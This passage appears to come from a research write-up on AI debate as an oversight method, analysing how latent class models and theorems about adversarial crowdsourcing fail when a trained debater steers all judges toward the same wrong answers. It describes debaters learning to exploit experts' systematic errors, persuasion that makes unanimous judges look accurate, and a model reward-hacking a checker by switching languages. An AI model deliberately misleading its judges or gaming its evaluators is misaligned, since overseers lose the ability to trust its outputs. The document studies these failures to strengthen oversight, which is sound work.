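Each additional point of shared error raises the agreement by 2 points and the corrected score by 2.5. When the errors match fully, the raw agreement is 10 points too high, and the correction adds another 7.5. The correction assumes the experts' mistakes made the judge's correct answers count as wrong, but here they made wrong answers count as correct.

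*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that matches 90% of them could be right 100% of the time, or only 80% if it reproduces every labeling error. The paper considers it generally unsafe to assume that a classifier's errors are unrelated to the labelers' errors. Without that assumption, true accuracy can only be given as a range, from the measured agreement minus the labels' error rate to the agreement plus that rate. If a classifier agrees with 80% of the labels and 10% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy is between 70% and 90%. Medicine has a precedent for reporting such a range. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess tests without a gold standard, describes one correction that gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single value.

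Training a debater can lead the judge to share the experts' mistakes even if the experts never read the debate. Suppose the experts label 90% of items correctly, and a developer rewards the debater whenever the judge's verdict matches the expert label. On those items, the debater earns nothing for leading the judge to a wrong answer. On the other 10%, it earns the full reward for leading the judge to the experts' wrong answer, and training penalizes it for arguing for the true one. If something about a question predicts the experts' mistakes, such as a popular misconception or a rule of thumb that fails in unusual cases, training will favor a debater that argues for the experts' wrong answer on such questions and for the truth elsewhere. The judge's errors then move toward the experts' errors. If the experts' mistakes were random slips, the debater could not learn to predict them, and the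 errors would stay independent on new questions.

This argument is a derivation, not an experimental result. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning in which a program checks a single model's answers against a key, so there is no judge to persuade. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes real labeling errors as often systematic, which the derivation requires. According to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), training reinforces a wrong label only if the model can produce that answer in its own attempts. Debaters can easily meet this condition, because one of the two sides is usually already arguing for the experts' answer.

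*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that training a model on wrong reference answers drawn from its own errors lowered its accuracy on five math benchmarks. The average loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. The review also describes a model that began answering in Chinese to escape a checker that rejected English, so models can learn the quirks of whatever scores them. This does not always happen. In one case, faulty tests of a model's computer programs inflated its reward, but the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps. None of these results shows whether a trained model's errors on new questions match the errors in the reference answers. Such matches would make the corrected score too high.

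### Questions with more than two answers

Two judges who both get a two-option question wrong have to agree, because there is only one wrong answer. With four options, they can make different mistakes. If their errors are independent and each wrong option is equally tempting, two mistaken judges pick the same one only a third of the time, and three mistaken judges do so a ninth of the time. Agreement is therefore better evidence of accuracy on four-option questions than on two-option ones, as long as the errors really are independent.

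Steering removes this advantage by concentrating the judges' errors on the answer the debater argues for. In the three-judge example with four options, agreement on ordinary items falls from 74.5% to 73% but stays at 100% on steered items. The model again estimates accuracy at 88% when it is actually 68%.

If a debater only confused the judges, so that they guessed at random among the four options on that 20% of items, their true accuracy would be 73%, and two judges would agree on 63% of all items. The model would then estimate 79% accuracy. This is too high, but it is lower than the 85% without interference, so the researcher would at least see the score move in the right direction. Agreement-based methods can therefore detect persuasion that makes judges erratic, but they count agreement on the same wrong answer as evidence of accuracy.

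### Can the model allow for dependence?

Latent class models need not assume that raters' errors are independent. Some include a separate term for each pair of raters whose errors may be linked. Others include a random effect, an unobserved quantity for each item that makes several raters more or less accurate on it together. Keddie and colleagues give each patient a random effect drawn from a bell curve, which might represent the severity of an infection. In their main simulations, the median sensitivity was 65%, and it ranged from 48% to 78% for the middle half of patients. Steering need not make accuracy vary so smoothly. In the three-judge example, accuracy is 85% on most items and zero on the rest.

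The number of judges also limits how many dependence terms a model can include. With *K* judges and two possible answers, a model can have at most 2 to the power *K*, minus 1, unknowns, as Asselineau, Paye and colleagues explain in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (2018). The basic model already uses all seven unknowns that three judges allow, so adding even one dependence term requires a fourth judge. Four judges allow 15 unknowns, and the basic model uses nine, which leaves room for six dependence terms. But there are 12 possible terms, because four judges form six pairs and each pair's errors can be linked separately when one answer is correct and when the other is.

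*An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* presents a method intended to estimate the dependence even with three tests and no prior information. By this count, any such method has to restrict the model in some other way, and its results depend on that restriction.

Dependence terms can work well when the analyst knows which errors are linked. Asselineau and colleagues compared five tests for a bacterial gut infection in 623 patients. Three were immunological tests that might make the same mistakes. The standard checks rejected a model that assumed independent errors, but not one that linked those three tests. The other two tests worked on different principles, so the linked three could be compared with them. A panel of debate judges may have no such outside comparison, because all the judges read the same arguments.

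In 2023, Keddie and colleagues simulated results for 500 people from four blood tests with linked errors and a culture test that was independent of them. When the blood tests were linked among infected people and the model ignored this, the 95% intervals for the culture test's specificity contained the true value only 8% of the time. They did no better when the model placed the link among uninfected people, but with the link in the right group, the figure was 97%. The faulty models underestimated the independent test's specificity, much as the unsteered judge was marked down in the earlier example. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when it is only suspected, because doing so usually loses little precision. They also found that assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect reference as perfect.

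Analysts who don't already know which tests are linked may not be able to tell from the data. In 2024 simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues, the standard checks rarely identified the linked pair. In one typical setting, the two linked tests agreed on 87% of patients and every other pair on 82%. The independence model accounted for the linked tests' higher agreement by overestimating their accuracy. It then predicted too little agreement between the two tests that had no link, so the checks flagged that pair instead. Across all settings, they wrongly flagged it 50 to 65% of the time. The model overestimated the sensitivity of the linked tests by a median of 9 points, and by as much as 40 in the worst settings. Its 95% intervals contained the true sensitivities about 18% of the time, and only 5% of the time in the largest samples.

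The exception was when the two unlinked tests were far more accurate than the linked ones. The unlinked tests then agreed with each other most, the checks found the right pair, and the estimates were unbiased or nearly so. Independent judges can anchor the model in this way, but only if they agree with each other more than the steered judges do.

Including every possible link does not solve the problem either. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues tried this with five tests in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2026), using a technique that shrinks unnecessary terms toward zero. Five tests allow 31 unknowns, exactly as many as the full model has. In the most complex setting, only 78% of the fits converged on a stable answer, and in the largest samples about half did. With 2,000 patients, the usual criterion found only 13 to 15% of the real links. Models given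 the correct links had much less bias than the independence model, though some bias remained in the complex settings.

Adding judges would not necessarily help, because even a correct description of the dependence can leave the accuracy undetermined. If the debater steers four judges as it steered three, the independence model no longer fits exactly, because the judges split evenly slightly more often than it predicts. A researcher would need about 1,600 items to have an 80% chance of detecting this misfit, and could naturally explain it by assuming that some questions are easy. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, examined how such assumptions about dependence affect the estimates. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, describe a model from their work that adds groups of patients whom every test classifies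 correctly.

That model would fit the steered judges' verdicts perfectly, with all the judges right on 20% of items and each judge 85% accurate on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 88%. In fact, all the judges are wrong on those 20%, so their accuracy is 68%. Because the two answers are correct equally often, both explanations predict the same frequency for every pattern of verdicts, however many judges there are. The data show that something other than independent judgment makes the judges unanimous on some items, but not whether it is an easy question or a misleading argument.

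Trusted labels can be used to distinguish these explanations. According to the National Institutes of Health's summary of Albert and Dodd's work, competing models of dependence are nearly impossible to tell apart in general, but with a small percentage of gold-standard results, the estimates are not sensitive to which model is used. In simulations by Koukounari and colleagues, labels for 20% of patients greatly improved the estimates, although some sensitivities were still off by up to 10 points in small samples. For the three steered judges, even a few labels would help if they came from people the debater had not influenced. If ten unanimous verdicts were chosen at random and checked, the chance of finding at least one mistake would be 2% under the independence model, but the true chance is 97%.

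## What is proved about crowds that contain adversarial labelers

Latent class models go wrong when raters make the same mistakes, even unintentionally. Researchers who study crowdsourcing, in which many people label or rate things online, also have to plan for raters who mislead on purpose. Businesses post fake reviews of their own and their rivals' products, and students who grade one another in online courses may collude to raise their marks. An adversarial labeler, or adversary, is a rater who may report anything, and may collude with others, to spoil the result.

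Several theorems show that a researcher can still learn the truth, or at least each rater's accuracy, from a crowd that contains adversaries. The theorems place few limits on what the adversaries do, but they depend on how many honest raters there are, how accurate those raters are, and usually whether their mistakes are independent.

### When most raters may be dishonest

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who wants to pick out the best items in a large collection. Each rater gives a random selection of the items scores between 0 and 1. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, where α can be well below half, but the manager does not know which ones. The other raters may collude, may know exactly how the reliable ones behave, and may choose each rating after seeing all the earlier ones.

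Reliable raters must make independent errors. They must also rank items roughly as the manager would, although some can be harsher than others. Formally, whenever the manager considers one item better than another, each reliable rater's average ratings must satisfy

difference in true quality ≤ L × difference in the rater's average ratings + a small allowance.

If every item is either good or bad and a reliable rater judges it correctly 60% of the time, good items get an average rating of 0.6 and bad ones 0.4. The difference is 0.2, so L is 5. In this case L equals 1/J, the factor by which the Rogan–Gladen estimator magnifies errors. L has a similar effect here, because the bound on the final error is proportional to L + 1.

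The method starts from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, and in a large crowd two raters have almost certainly never rated the same item, so the manager cannot compare them directly. The algorithm therefore estimates which items each rater would put in the top share β if they had rated every item. Reliable raters should have nearly the same list, so the completed table should contain a large block of matching rows.

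The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows, so a table of identical rows has rank one. The algorithm therefore looks for lists that contain as many highly rated items as possible while keeping the table close to low rank. Rank is hard to optimize, so the algorithm limits the nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values), a related quantity that a computer can handle efficiently.

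If the reliable raters make up at least a fraction α of the crowd, there can be at most 1/α non-overlapping groups of that size, or three when α is 0.3. The manager can rate a few randomly chosen items and pick the group whose list best fits those ratings. The algorithm does this without dividing the raters into groups. It scores each rater's list against the manager's ratings, averages the best-scoring fraction α of the lists, and turns the average into a definite selection. An adversary's list can enter the average only by scoring well on the manager's sample, and adversaries cannot tailor their lists to that sample because the manager rates items after everyone else has finished.

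The algorithm limits adversaries in two ways. It gives every list the same maximum length, so a spammer can't gain influence by giving top marks to half the items when only a tenth are good. It also caps the nuclear norm of all the lists together. Adversaries could distort an honest rater's list by using up this shared allowance, but the hardest part of the proof shows that the distortion stays small.

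With probability at least 99%, the average quality of the selected items is at most ε below that of the true best items. When there are as many items as raters, this guarantee requires each rater to provide a number of ratings proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴), and the manager to provide a number proportional to log(1/(αβε))/(βε²). Neither number depends on the size of the crowd. Steinhardt and colleagues do not give the constants of proportionality, so the table below sets them to 1 and shows only how the workload changes. It assumes the manager wants the best half of the items (β = 0.5).

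| Reliable share α | Error tolerance ε | Ratings per rater | Ratings by the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 80,000 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 160,000 | 738 |

Halving the reliable share multiplies each rater's work by 8 but hardly affects the manager's. Halving the error tolerance multiplies each rater's work by 16 and the manager's by about 5. Nobody can rate more items than there are, so the guarantee covers only crowds with at least as many members as the third column shows, up to the unknown constant. Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' workload could probably be lower. The manager's workload is close to the minimum, because when α is no larger than β, every method needs at least on the order of 1/(βε²) manager ratings.

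### Why the manager has to rate anything

If fewer than half the raters are reliable, no analysis of their reports can succeed without outside information. Suppose 40 of 100 raters are reliable, and they tend to rate items 1, 2 and 3 highly and items 4, 5 and 6 poorly. Another 40 copy their habits exactly, including their error rate, but rate the items as if they had been shuffled, favoring items 1, 4 and 6. The remaining 20 answer at random. An analyst who has only the reports can't tell which group of 40 is reliable.

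The reports now contain two groups of equal size and consistency. They would look the same if items 1, 4 and 6 were the good ones and the two groups had swapped roles. The manager can tell which case holds by rating items on which the groups differ, such as 2 and 4. Trusted labels resolved a similar ambiguity for the four steered judges.

### When honest raters are just over half

If most raters are honest, adversaries cannot form an equally large rival group. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) proves that a researcher can then estimate every rater's accuracy without trusted labels. The theorem covers questions with two possible answers and requires at least *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* raters to be honest, meaning that each one's error rate is below 50% and does not vary between questions. With 100 raters, up to 48 can be adversaries.

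An adversary's error rate can vary from question to question in any way, so a group of adversaries can agree in advance to give the same wrong answers to particular questions. However, each answer can depend only on the question, so adversaries cannot react to other raters' answers.

The method uses the agreement formula from the three-judge example, but splits the share of questions that both raters get wrong into what chance would produce and an excess:

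agreement = 1 − first error rate − second error rate + 2 × (product of the error rates) + 2 × covariance.

The covariance is positive if the two raters tend to err on the same questions. An honest rater is equally likely to err on any question, so the covariance between an honest rater and any other rater, even an adversary, is zero.

The equations alone have many solutions, because each pair of raters supplies one equation but adds one unknown covariance, and the raters' error rates are also unknown. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that at most one of these solutions has *n*/2 + 2 raters with error rates below 50% and no covariance with anyone. With 100 raters, any two sets of 52 share at least four members, so two such solutions would have at least four honest raters in common. Three honest raters are enough to determine one another's error rates, as in the earlier example with judges A,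 B and C. Their agreement with each remaining rater then determines that rater's error rate, leaving only the covariances among the remaining raters to calculate.

The three steered judges from the earlier example are 68% accurate, although the latent class model puts them at 88%. Adding seven judges whom the debater never sways, and who are 85% accurate on every item, makes ten judges with exactly the required number of honest ones. Among any three of the seven, each pair agrees on 74.5% of items, which gives the correct accuracy of 85%, or a margin over guessing of 0.7. Each steered judge agrees with each of the seven on 62.6% of items. Doubling that rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.252, which divided by 0.7 is a margin of 0.36, or an accuracy of 68%. The method therefore finds the steered judges' true accuracy and attributes their high agreement with one another to covariance.

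A researcher does not know which judges are honest, so they might start from the three steered ones instead. The calculation would then give those three the same false 88% accuracy as before and the other seven 66% each. But those seven agree with one another much more often than judges with 66% accuracy should, so the calculation gives them large covariances. That leaves only three judges with no covariances when there should be seven, so the researcher can reject this solution.

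The algorithm tries many groups of three raters. If every rater has answered every question, about 35 random groups are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability, ignoring sampling error in the agreement rates. The researcher can then estimate the answers with a vote that gives more weight to accurate raters and, in one version, leaves out those with large covariances.

If only half the raters are honest, their agreement rates may not show which half. Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a set of agreement rates that fits two explanations. In one, the first half of the raters are honest and accurate, while the second half are less accurate and make correlated errors. In the other, the two halves swap roles. Every rater is better than chance in both explanations, so requiring better-than-chance accuracy does not rule out either one. The rule also requires every rater to be honest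 in a group of four and allows only one adversary in a group of six.

Agreement rates measured on a limited number of questions contain errors. The theorem bounds the error in each estimated accuracy by a constant times the fourth root of the largest of these errors. Errors in agreement rates shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many questions. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual errors in the accuracy estimates may shrink faster.

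### Discarding extreme estimates

That guarantee requires most pairs of raters to have answered many of the same questions. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) relaxes this requirement. In its model, each honest rater also has one fixed accuracy and, when wrong on a question with more than two options, picks among the wrong answers at random.

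For two honest raters on a two-option question, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their margins over guessing. The table of these values for every pair is therefore a multiplication table, so it has rank one. A similar calculation works with more options. Many entries may be missing because the two raters have no questions in common. An adversary can make every entry in their own row and column arbitrarily wrong, and the researcher does not know which row and column those are.

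The algorithm starts with a guess at every rater's margin and repeatedly improves it. To update one rater's margin, it divides each known product by the current estimate for the other rater in the pair, which gives a separate estimate from each partner. It then discards up to *F* of the highest estimates and up to *F* of the lowest, and averages the rest. Suppose four honest partners imply a margin of 0.8 and one adversary implies 2.0. With *F* = 1, the algorithm discards the 2.0 and one of the 0.8s, so the average is still 0.8. Without the discarding, a single adversary could shift the estimate by any amount.

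Whether the algorithm works depends on which pairs of raters have questions in common. These pairs form a network in which two raters are linked if they share questions. Ma and Olshevsky prove that, when no rater is linked to more than *F* adversaries, the algorithm recovers the honest raters' values if and only if the network is "(2*F* + 1)-robust". This means that for any two separate groups of raters, at least one group has a member with 2*F* + 1 or more links to raters outside that group. After up to 2*F* values are discarded, that member still has at least one from outside, so no group can settle on a wrong estimate of its own.

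For random networks, they give the number of links needed and show that it is nearly the smallest possible for a broad class of algorithms. The tolerable share of adversaries is just under 1 / (2 log log *n*), which falls toward zero as the crowd grows, so the theorem doesn't cover any fixed share in crowds of every size. But the limit falls so slowly that it would still be about 16% in a crowd of 10 billion, more than the world's population. The result is asymptotic, so that figure is only a guide for a real crowd. The theorems also treat the honest entries as exact and don't account for sampling error in agreement rates, as Kleindessner and Awasthi do.

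### Reputation scores from disagreement

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, penalize raters for disagreeing with others. In their simpler algorithm, the raters on each side of a disagreement split a penalty of 1 equally. If seven raters say yes and two say no, each yes rater gets a penalty of 1/7 and each no rater gets 1/2. A rater's score is their average penalty over the disputed questions they answered, and a high score marks them as suspect.

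The algorithm works against adversaries who say yes to everything. Giving every item the same label is common, and about 30%, 17% and 9% of raters did so in three real datasets. Under the theorem, raters who always say yes receive higher expected penalties than honest ones if two conditions hold. First, the share of honest raters times their average accuracy must exceed 1/2, so if 70% are honest, they must be right more than about 71% of the time. Second, the honest share must be larger when yes is the correct answer more often, because raters who always say yes are then right more often and harder to distinguish from honest ones. In large crowds, the algorithm catches nearly all these adversaries if each rater labels a number of items that grows with the logarithm of the crowd's size. It also flags some honest raters with low accuracy.

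Colluders can defeat the simple penalty even when they are a small part of the crowd. Suppose a thousand honest raters never make a mistake, but each labels only a few items, and every item gets three honest labels. Four adversaries each label every item, always incorrectly. Each honest label receives a penalty of 1/3 and each false one 1/4, so the honest raters look less reliable. Majority voting gets every item wrong, and so does the Dawid–Skene method if it starts from the majority's answers.

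Jagabathula and colleagues also prove a limit on every method that uses only the labels and treats raters and items as interchangeable. Suppose only three honest raters labeled a set of 40 items. Three adversaries can copy their pattern of labels on those items with every answer reversed. The labels are then the same whether the honest raters or the adversaries are right, so any such method gives the same answers in both cases, and in one of them it gets at least half of the 40 items wrong. In general, *k* adversaries can cause errors on half of the largest set of items whose honest labels all come from the same *k* or fewer raters. This holds even if the honest raters are perfect and far outnumber the adversaries. The shuffled-items argument needed a dishonest group as large as the honest one across the whole crowd, but here the adversaries only have to match the number of honest raters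 on part of the data.

Their second algorithm comes close to this limit. For each disputed item, it selects one rater who said yes and one who said no, and gives each a penalty of 1. It selects raters so that the penalties are spread as evenly as possible over the crowd. A few adversaries who dispute thousands of items still get large totals, because nobody else on their side can share the penalties. For each item, the algorithm then uses the answer from the selected rater with the lower total.

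The theorem for this algorithm allows adversaries who know all the honest labels and can use any strategy. It assumes that a fraction of the honest raters make mistakes while the rest are always right, and that every item has at least one correct honest label. An honest rater's load is the number of items assigned to that rater when the algorithm spreads the honest labels this way. The number of spoiled items is at most the sum of the N largest loads, where N is twice the number of adversaries plus the number of honest raters who make mistakes.

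If honest raters make no mistakes and none has a load above 5, ten adversaries can spoil at most 20 × 5 = 100 items, even out of many thousands. If 10% of 2,000 honest raters make mistakes, the bound rises to 220 × 5 = 1,100. Ordinary mistakes add 1,000 to the bound, far more than the 100 from the ten adversaries. When the honest raters make no mistakes and all have different loads, the bound is within a constant factor of the best any method could achieve.

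### Finding honest raters by their pattern of agreement

Most of these methods give an honest rater one accuracy for all questions. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses the full Dawid–Skene model, in which a rater can have a different error rate for each true answer and can favor some wrong answers over others. With *K* possible answers, a table of *K*² probabilities describes each honest rater.

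Honest raters must do better than random guessing, and their errors must be independent given the true answer. They must also differ enough from one another for their patterns of agreement to be informative. There must be more than *K*² of them, where *K* is the number of answer options, so two-option questions need at least five honest raters and five-option questions need at least 26. The adversaries can see the questions and coordinate freely, but they cannot see the honest raters' answers.

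Under these assumptions, an honest rater's rates of agreement with everyone else are combinations of at most *K*² basic patterns. The adversaries' rates of agreement with one another need not fit those patterns. The algorithm separates the low-rank part of the table of agreement rates from isolated irregularities, then divides the raters into two groups according to which patterns fit them.

The algorithm still has to identify the honest group. It can select the larger group or the one that contains a rater whom the researcher already trusts. A trusted rater serves the same purpose as the manager's ratings and could in principle let the method work when most raters are adversaries. However, Traganitis and Giannakis do not prove that the algorithm finds the right groups. They derive the structure of the agreement table, test the method in simulations, and leave the theoretical analysis to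 future work.

### One question and no track record

All the methods so far need many similar questions, because they learn about raters from repeated answers. Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study a single yes-or-no question put to a panel, such as a jury with some bribed members. If at most *k* members may be corrupt, they use the truncated mean, which drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averages the rest.

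Suppose nine judges vote, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Two of the judges are corrupt, and five of the nine vote yes. The truncated mean drops the two highest and two lowest reports, which removes two yes votes and two no votes. Three yes votes and two no votes remain, so the truncated mean is 3/5 = 0.6. With seven or more yes votes it would be 1, and with two or fewer it would be 0.

The corrupt judges may know the correct answer and everyone else's vote, and they may collude. The honest judges report what they believe and all have the same error rates. Their errors can be correlated in any way, whereas most of the other theorems require honest raters to err independently.

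Guo and Kong measure a rule by its regret. This is the average distance between the rule's output and the correct answer, minus the smallest average that an ideal analyst could achieve by seeing only the honest votes and knowing how the judges' mistakes are linked. Writing γ for the share of corrupt judges, the worst-case regret of the truncated mean is

regret = honest judge's error rate × (1 − γ) / (1 − 2γ).

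If honest judges are wrong 15% of the time and two of nine judges are corrupt, this is 0.15 × 7/5 = 0.21.

The upper bound comes from the worst case, in which both corrupt judges vote for the wrong answer. If *w* of the seven honest judges are also wrong, there are *w* + 2 wrong votes. Dropping two votes from each end leaves *w* wrong votes out of five, so the result is *w*/5 away from the correct answer, or 1 away if *w* is more than five. On average *w* is 7 × 0.15 = 1.05, so the average distance is at most 1.05/5 = 0.21. This bound holds even if the honest judges' mistakes are correlated, because correlation doesn't change their average number. A plain average of all nine votes could be (1.05 + 2)/9 = 0.34 away.

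The regret depends on the share of corrupt judges but not on the size of the panel, so it would still be 0.21 with 18 judges, four of them corrupt. More judges do not help because the honest ones may all make the same mistakes. Even with no corrupt judges, the formula gives 0.15, the error rate of a single judge.

Guo and Kong prove that no other rule has a lower worst-case regret, provided that γ is below four limits that depend on the honest judges' error rates and on how likely each answer is in advance. If both answers are equally likely and honest judges are equally accurate on each, the strictest limit is that

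(1 − γ) × honest judge's accuracy ≥ 1/2.

In other words, correct votes from honest judges must make up at least half of all votes on average. Jagabathula and colleagues need almost the same condition for their simple penalty. If honest judges are 85% accurate, up to 41% of all judges can be corrupt, which allows three out of nine. If they are 60% accurate, the limit is about 17%, or one out of nine. Beyond the limit, the best rule is to ignore the votes and always give the same answer. At the limit, the regret formula gives 0.5, which is also the regret of always answering yes when both answers are equally likely.

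The researcher needs to know *k*, but a wrong guess raises the regret only roughly in proportion to the size of the mistake. The result is less favorable if the penalty is the squared distance from the correct answer, because the best rule then depends on the honest judges' error rates. If nobody knows either those rates or how likely each answer is, no rule beats always reporting 0.5. If both are known and match the example, the best rule reports 0.56 instead of 0.6 for five yes votes, and always stays between 0.21 and 0.79.

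For questions with more than two options, where the rule has to name one answer, the best rule removes *k* votes from each option and follows one of the remaining votes at random. This again holds only when the share of corrupt judges is small enough. Guo and Kong also find that a small group of adversaries can do serious damage in more general settings, where experts can have different error rates and give more detailed reports than yes or no.

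### The assumptions side by side

The entry for Jagabathula and colleagues describes their second algorithm, whose guarantee covers adversaries with any strategy.

| Work | Who may lie | What honest raters must satisfy | What the researcher also needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Any share below 1 − α, even a majority, with full knowledge | Independent errors; rank items roughly as the manager does | A few ratings by the manager | Selects items nearly as good as the best ones |
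| Kleindessner and Awasthi | Up to *n*/2 − 2 raters, with a plan fixed in advance | One error rate each, below 50% on every question | Many questions in common; an upper limit on honest error rates | Estimates everyone's accuracy |
| Ma and Olshevsky | At most *F* of any rater's partners | One accuracy each; independent errors | The value of *F*; a well-connected network of raters | Recovers honest raters' accuracy from exact agreement data |
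| Jagabathula and colleagues | *k* raters who know all honest labels | Most are always right; at least one correct label per item | Nothing further | Limits the number of spoiled items |
| Traganitis and Giannakis | All but *K*² + 1 raters in principle, without seeing honest answers | Better than random; independent errors | One trusted rater or an honest majority | No proof that it finds the adversaries |
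| Guo and Kong | *k* judges who know the answer and all votes | Same error rates; mistakes may be linked | The value of *k*, within the limits on γ | Lowest worst-case regret on a single question |

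## Why those proofs do not cover an adversary who writes the arguments

The labels form a table with one row for each judge and one column for each question. An adversarial judge controls one row. The crowd theorems allow some rows to contain arbitrary labels, because the honest judges supply enough good labels to outvote or expose the bad ones. In a debate, every judge may report honestly, but they all read the same misleading argument, so a persuasive debater can make the labels wrong in an entire column.

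For example, suppose five judges answer five questions, and 5 of the 25 labels are wrong.

| Where the wrong labels are | Wrong labels per question | Questions the majority gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge errs once, on a different question | 1 | 0 of 5 |
| One judge errs every time | 1 | 0 of 5 |
| All five judges err on the same question | 5 on one question, 0 on the rest | 1 of 5 |

If one row is corrupt, every column still has four good labels, but a corrupt column has none, so comparing the judges' labels cannot recover its answer.

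### Nine judges who read the same argument

Suppose each of nine judges is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 2% of questions. If the debater instead misleads all nine on the same 20% of questions, the majority is wrong on 20%. Giving some judges more weight does not help, because all nine vote the same way on every question.

A panel can even do worse than a single judge. In each row of the next table, every judge is wrong on 20% of questions overall.

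| Pattern of errors | One judge | Majority of 9 | Majority of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 2% | almost 0% |
| All judges err on the same 20% of questions | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On the same third of questions, each judge has a 60% chance of erring | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| The debater persuades just enough judges to win a vote | 20% | 36% | 40% |

In the third row, the debater makes the wrong answer only somewhat more convincing than the right one, so a larger panel chooses the wrong answer more reliably. In the last row, the debater persuades no more judges than it needs. Nine judges cast 1.8 wrong votes per question on average, and a wrong majority needs five, so the debater can win the majority vote on at most 1.8/5 = 36% of questions.

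Guo and Kong cite an earlier proof about panels of equally accurate, honest judges whose errors may be linked in any way. It shows that, under mild conditions, the safest way to decide is to follow one judge chosen at random. That would bring the last two rows back to 20%, but the other eight judges would add nothing.

Judges can make the same mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

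Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, proved a general limit on such panels. In their model, the truth produces a body of evidence, and the jurors see only that evidence. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would, and jurors depart from that interpretation independently of one another. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal interpretation, so the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors cannot correct for misleading evidence, such as, in one of the paper's examples, an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene.

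This also limits what a unanimous verdict can prove. If two answers are equally likely and nine judges with 80% accuracy err independently, the odds that a unanimous verdict is right are 4^9 to 1, or 262,144 to 1. If they all follow the same evidence, and it misleads them 20% of the time, the odds are only 4 to 1, however many judges there are. Dietrich and List add in the 2004 version of their paper that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

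A debater chooses its evidence, whereas the wind moves a hair by chance. Training can therefore lower the limit by making misleading evidence more common. A debater may also persuade most jurors to misread evidence that an ideal observer would interpret correctly. This violates the model's competence assumption and produces the pattern in the third row of the table.

### Which assumptions fail

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that each answer from a reliable rater is independent of all the answers before it. That assumption fails when the debater misleads all nine judges on the same 20% of questions, because the second judge then has a 20% chance of erring overall but a 100% chance on any question the first judge got wrong.

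Considering each question separately can restore independence, because judges who are certain to err on a question give ratings that don't vary and so can't be correlated. But the other condition on reliable raters, that they rank items roughly as the manager would, then fails. Suppose the judges always accept a steered wrong answer and accept ordinary correct answers 80% of the time. The wrong answer's average rating is 0.2 higher than a correct one's, although its true quality is lower by 1. The theorem's inequality can then hold only if its "small allowance" is greater than 1. The final error bound includes that allowance, and quality runs only from 0 to 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

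The other theorems stop applying for related reasons. Kleindessner and Awasthi require an honest rater's error rate to be below 50% on every question, but on a steered question it is 100%. The second algorithm of Jagabathula and colleagues needs at least one correct honest label per item, and a steered question has none. The algorithm would also skip the question, because it uses only items on which raters disagree. Guo and Kong's truncated mean allows honest judges to make linked mistakes, but its guarantee is never better than a single judge's error rate. If persuasion raises that rate, the guarantee gets worse.

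### When some judges resist persuasion

The theorems still apply if some judges resist persuasion on every question, with the persuadable judges counted as adversaries. In the earlier panel of ten, the seven judges whom the debater never swayed were enough to reveal the true accuracy of the other three. A panel of nine would also need seven resistant judges under Kleindessner and Awasthi's rule.

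The method of Steinhardt and colleagues needs only a minority of raters to be resistant, if the crowd is large and the manager rates some items. The manager's ratings must be right on average and independent of the adversaries. A manager who has read the debater's arguments may not meet these requirements, because the arguments can mislead the manager too.

A judge also has to resist persuasion on every subject, not only the one they know well. If a debater can persuade a doctor about law and a lawyer about medicine, neither judge's row of the table is honest throughout. If the debater persuades exactly five of the nine judges on some questions and none on the rest, each judge could resist on 80% of questions and the majority would still be wrong on 36%.

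Some evidence suggests that resistance depends on what a judge already believes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave AI judges either true or false beliefs before the debate. Across several multi-judge formats, judges with true beliefs gained 4.0 to 7.9 percentage points of accuracy during the debate, while judges with false beliefs lost 1.7 to 12.6 points. So a judge who seems resistant may simply have started with the right belief.

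Agreement alone cannot show that resistant judges exist. To find them, a researcher would need to test judges on questions with trusted answers, use a debater trained against those judges, and check each judge's errors on each type of question. If a judge resisted 300 attempts in a row, the researcher could be 95% confident that attempts of the same kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. That figure would not apply to question types missing from the test or to a debater that kept training afterward.

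### When one adversary is enough

Even if a panel includes a judge who knows the truth, a single question may not reveal which judge that is. Guo and Kong avoid this difficulty in their main results by assuming that all honest judges are equally accurate. In an appendix, they drop that assumption and let judges report probabilities.

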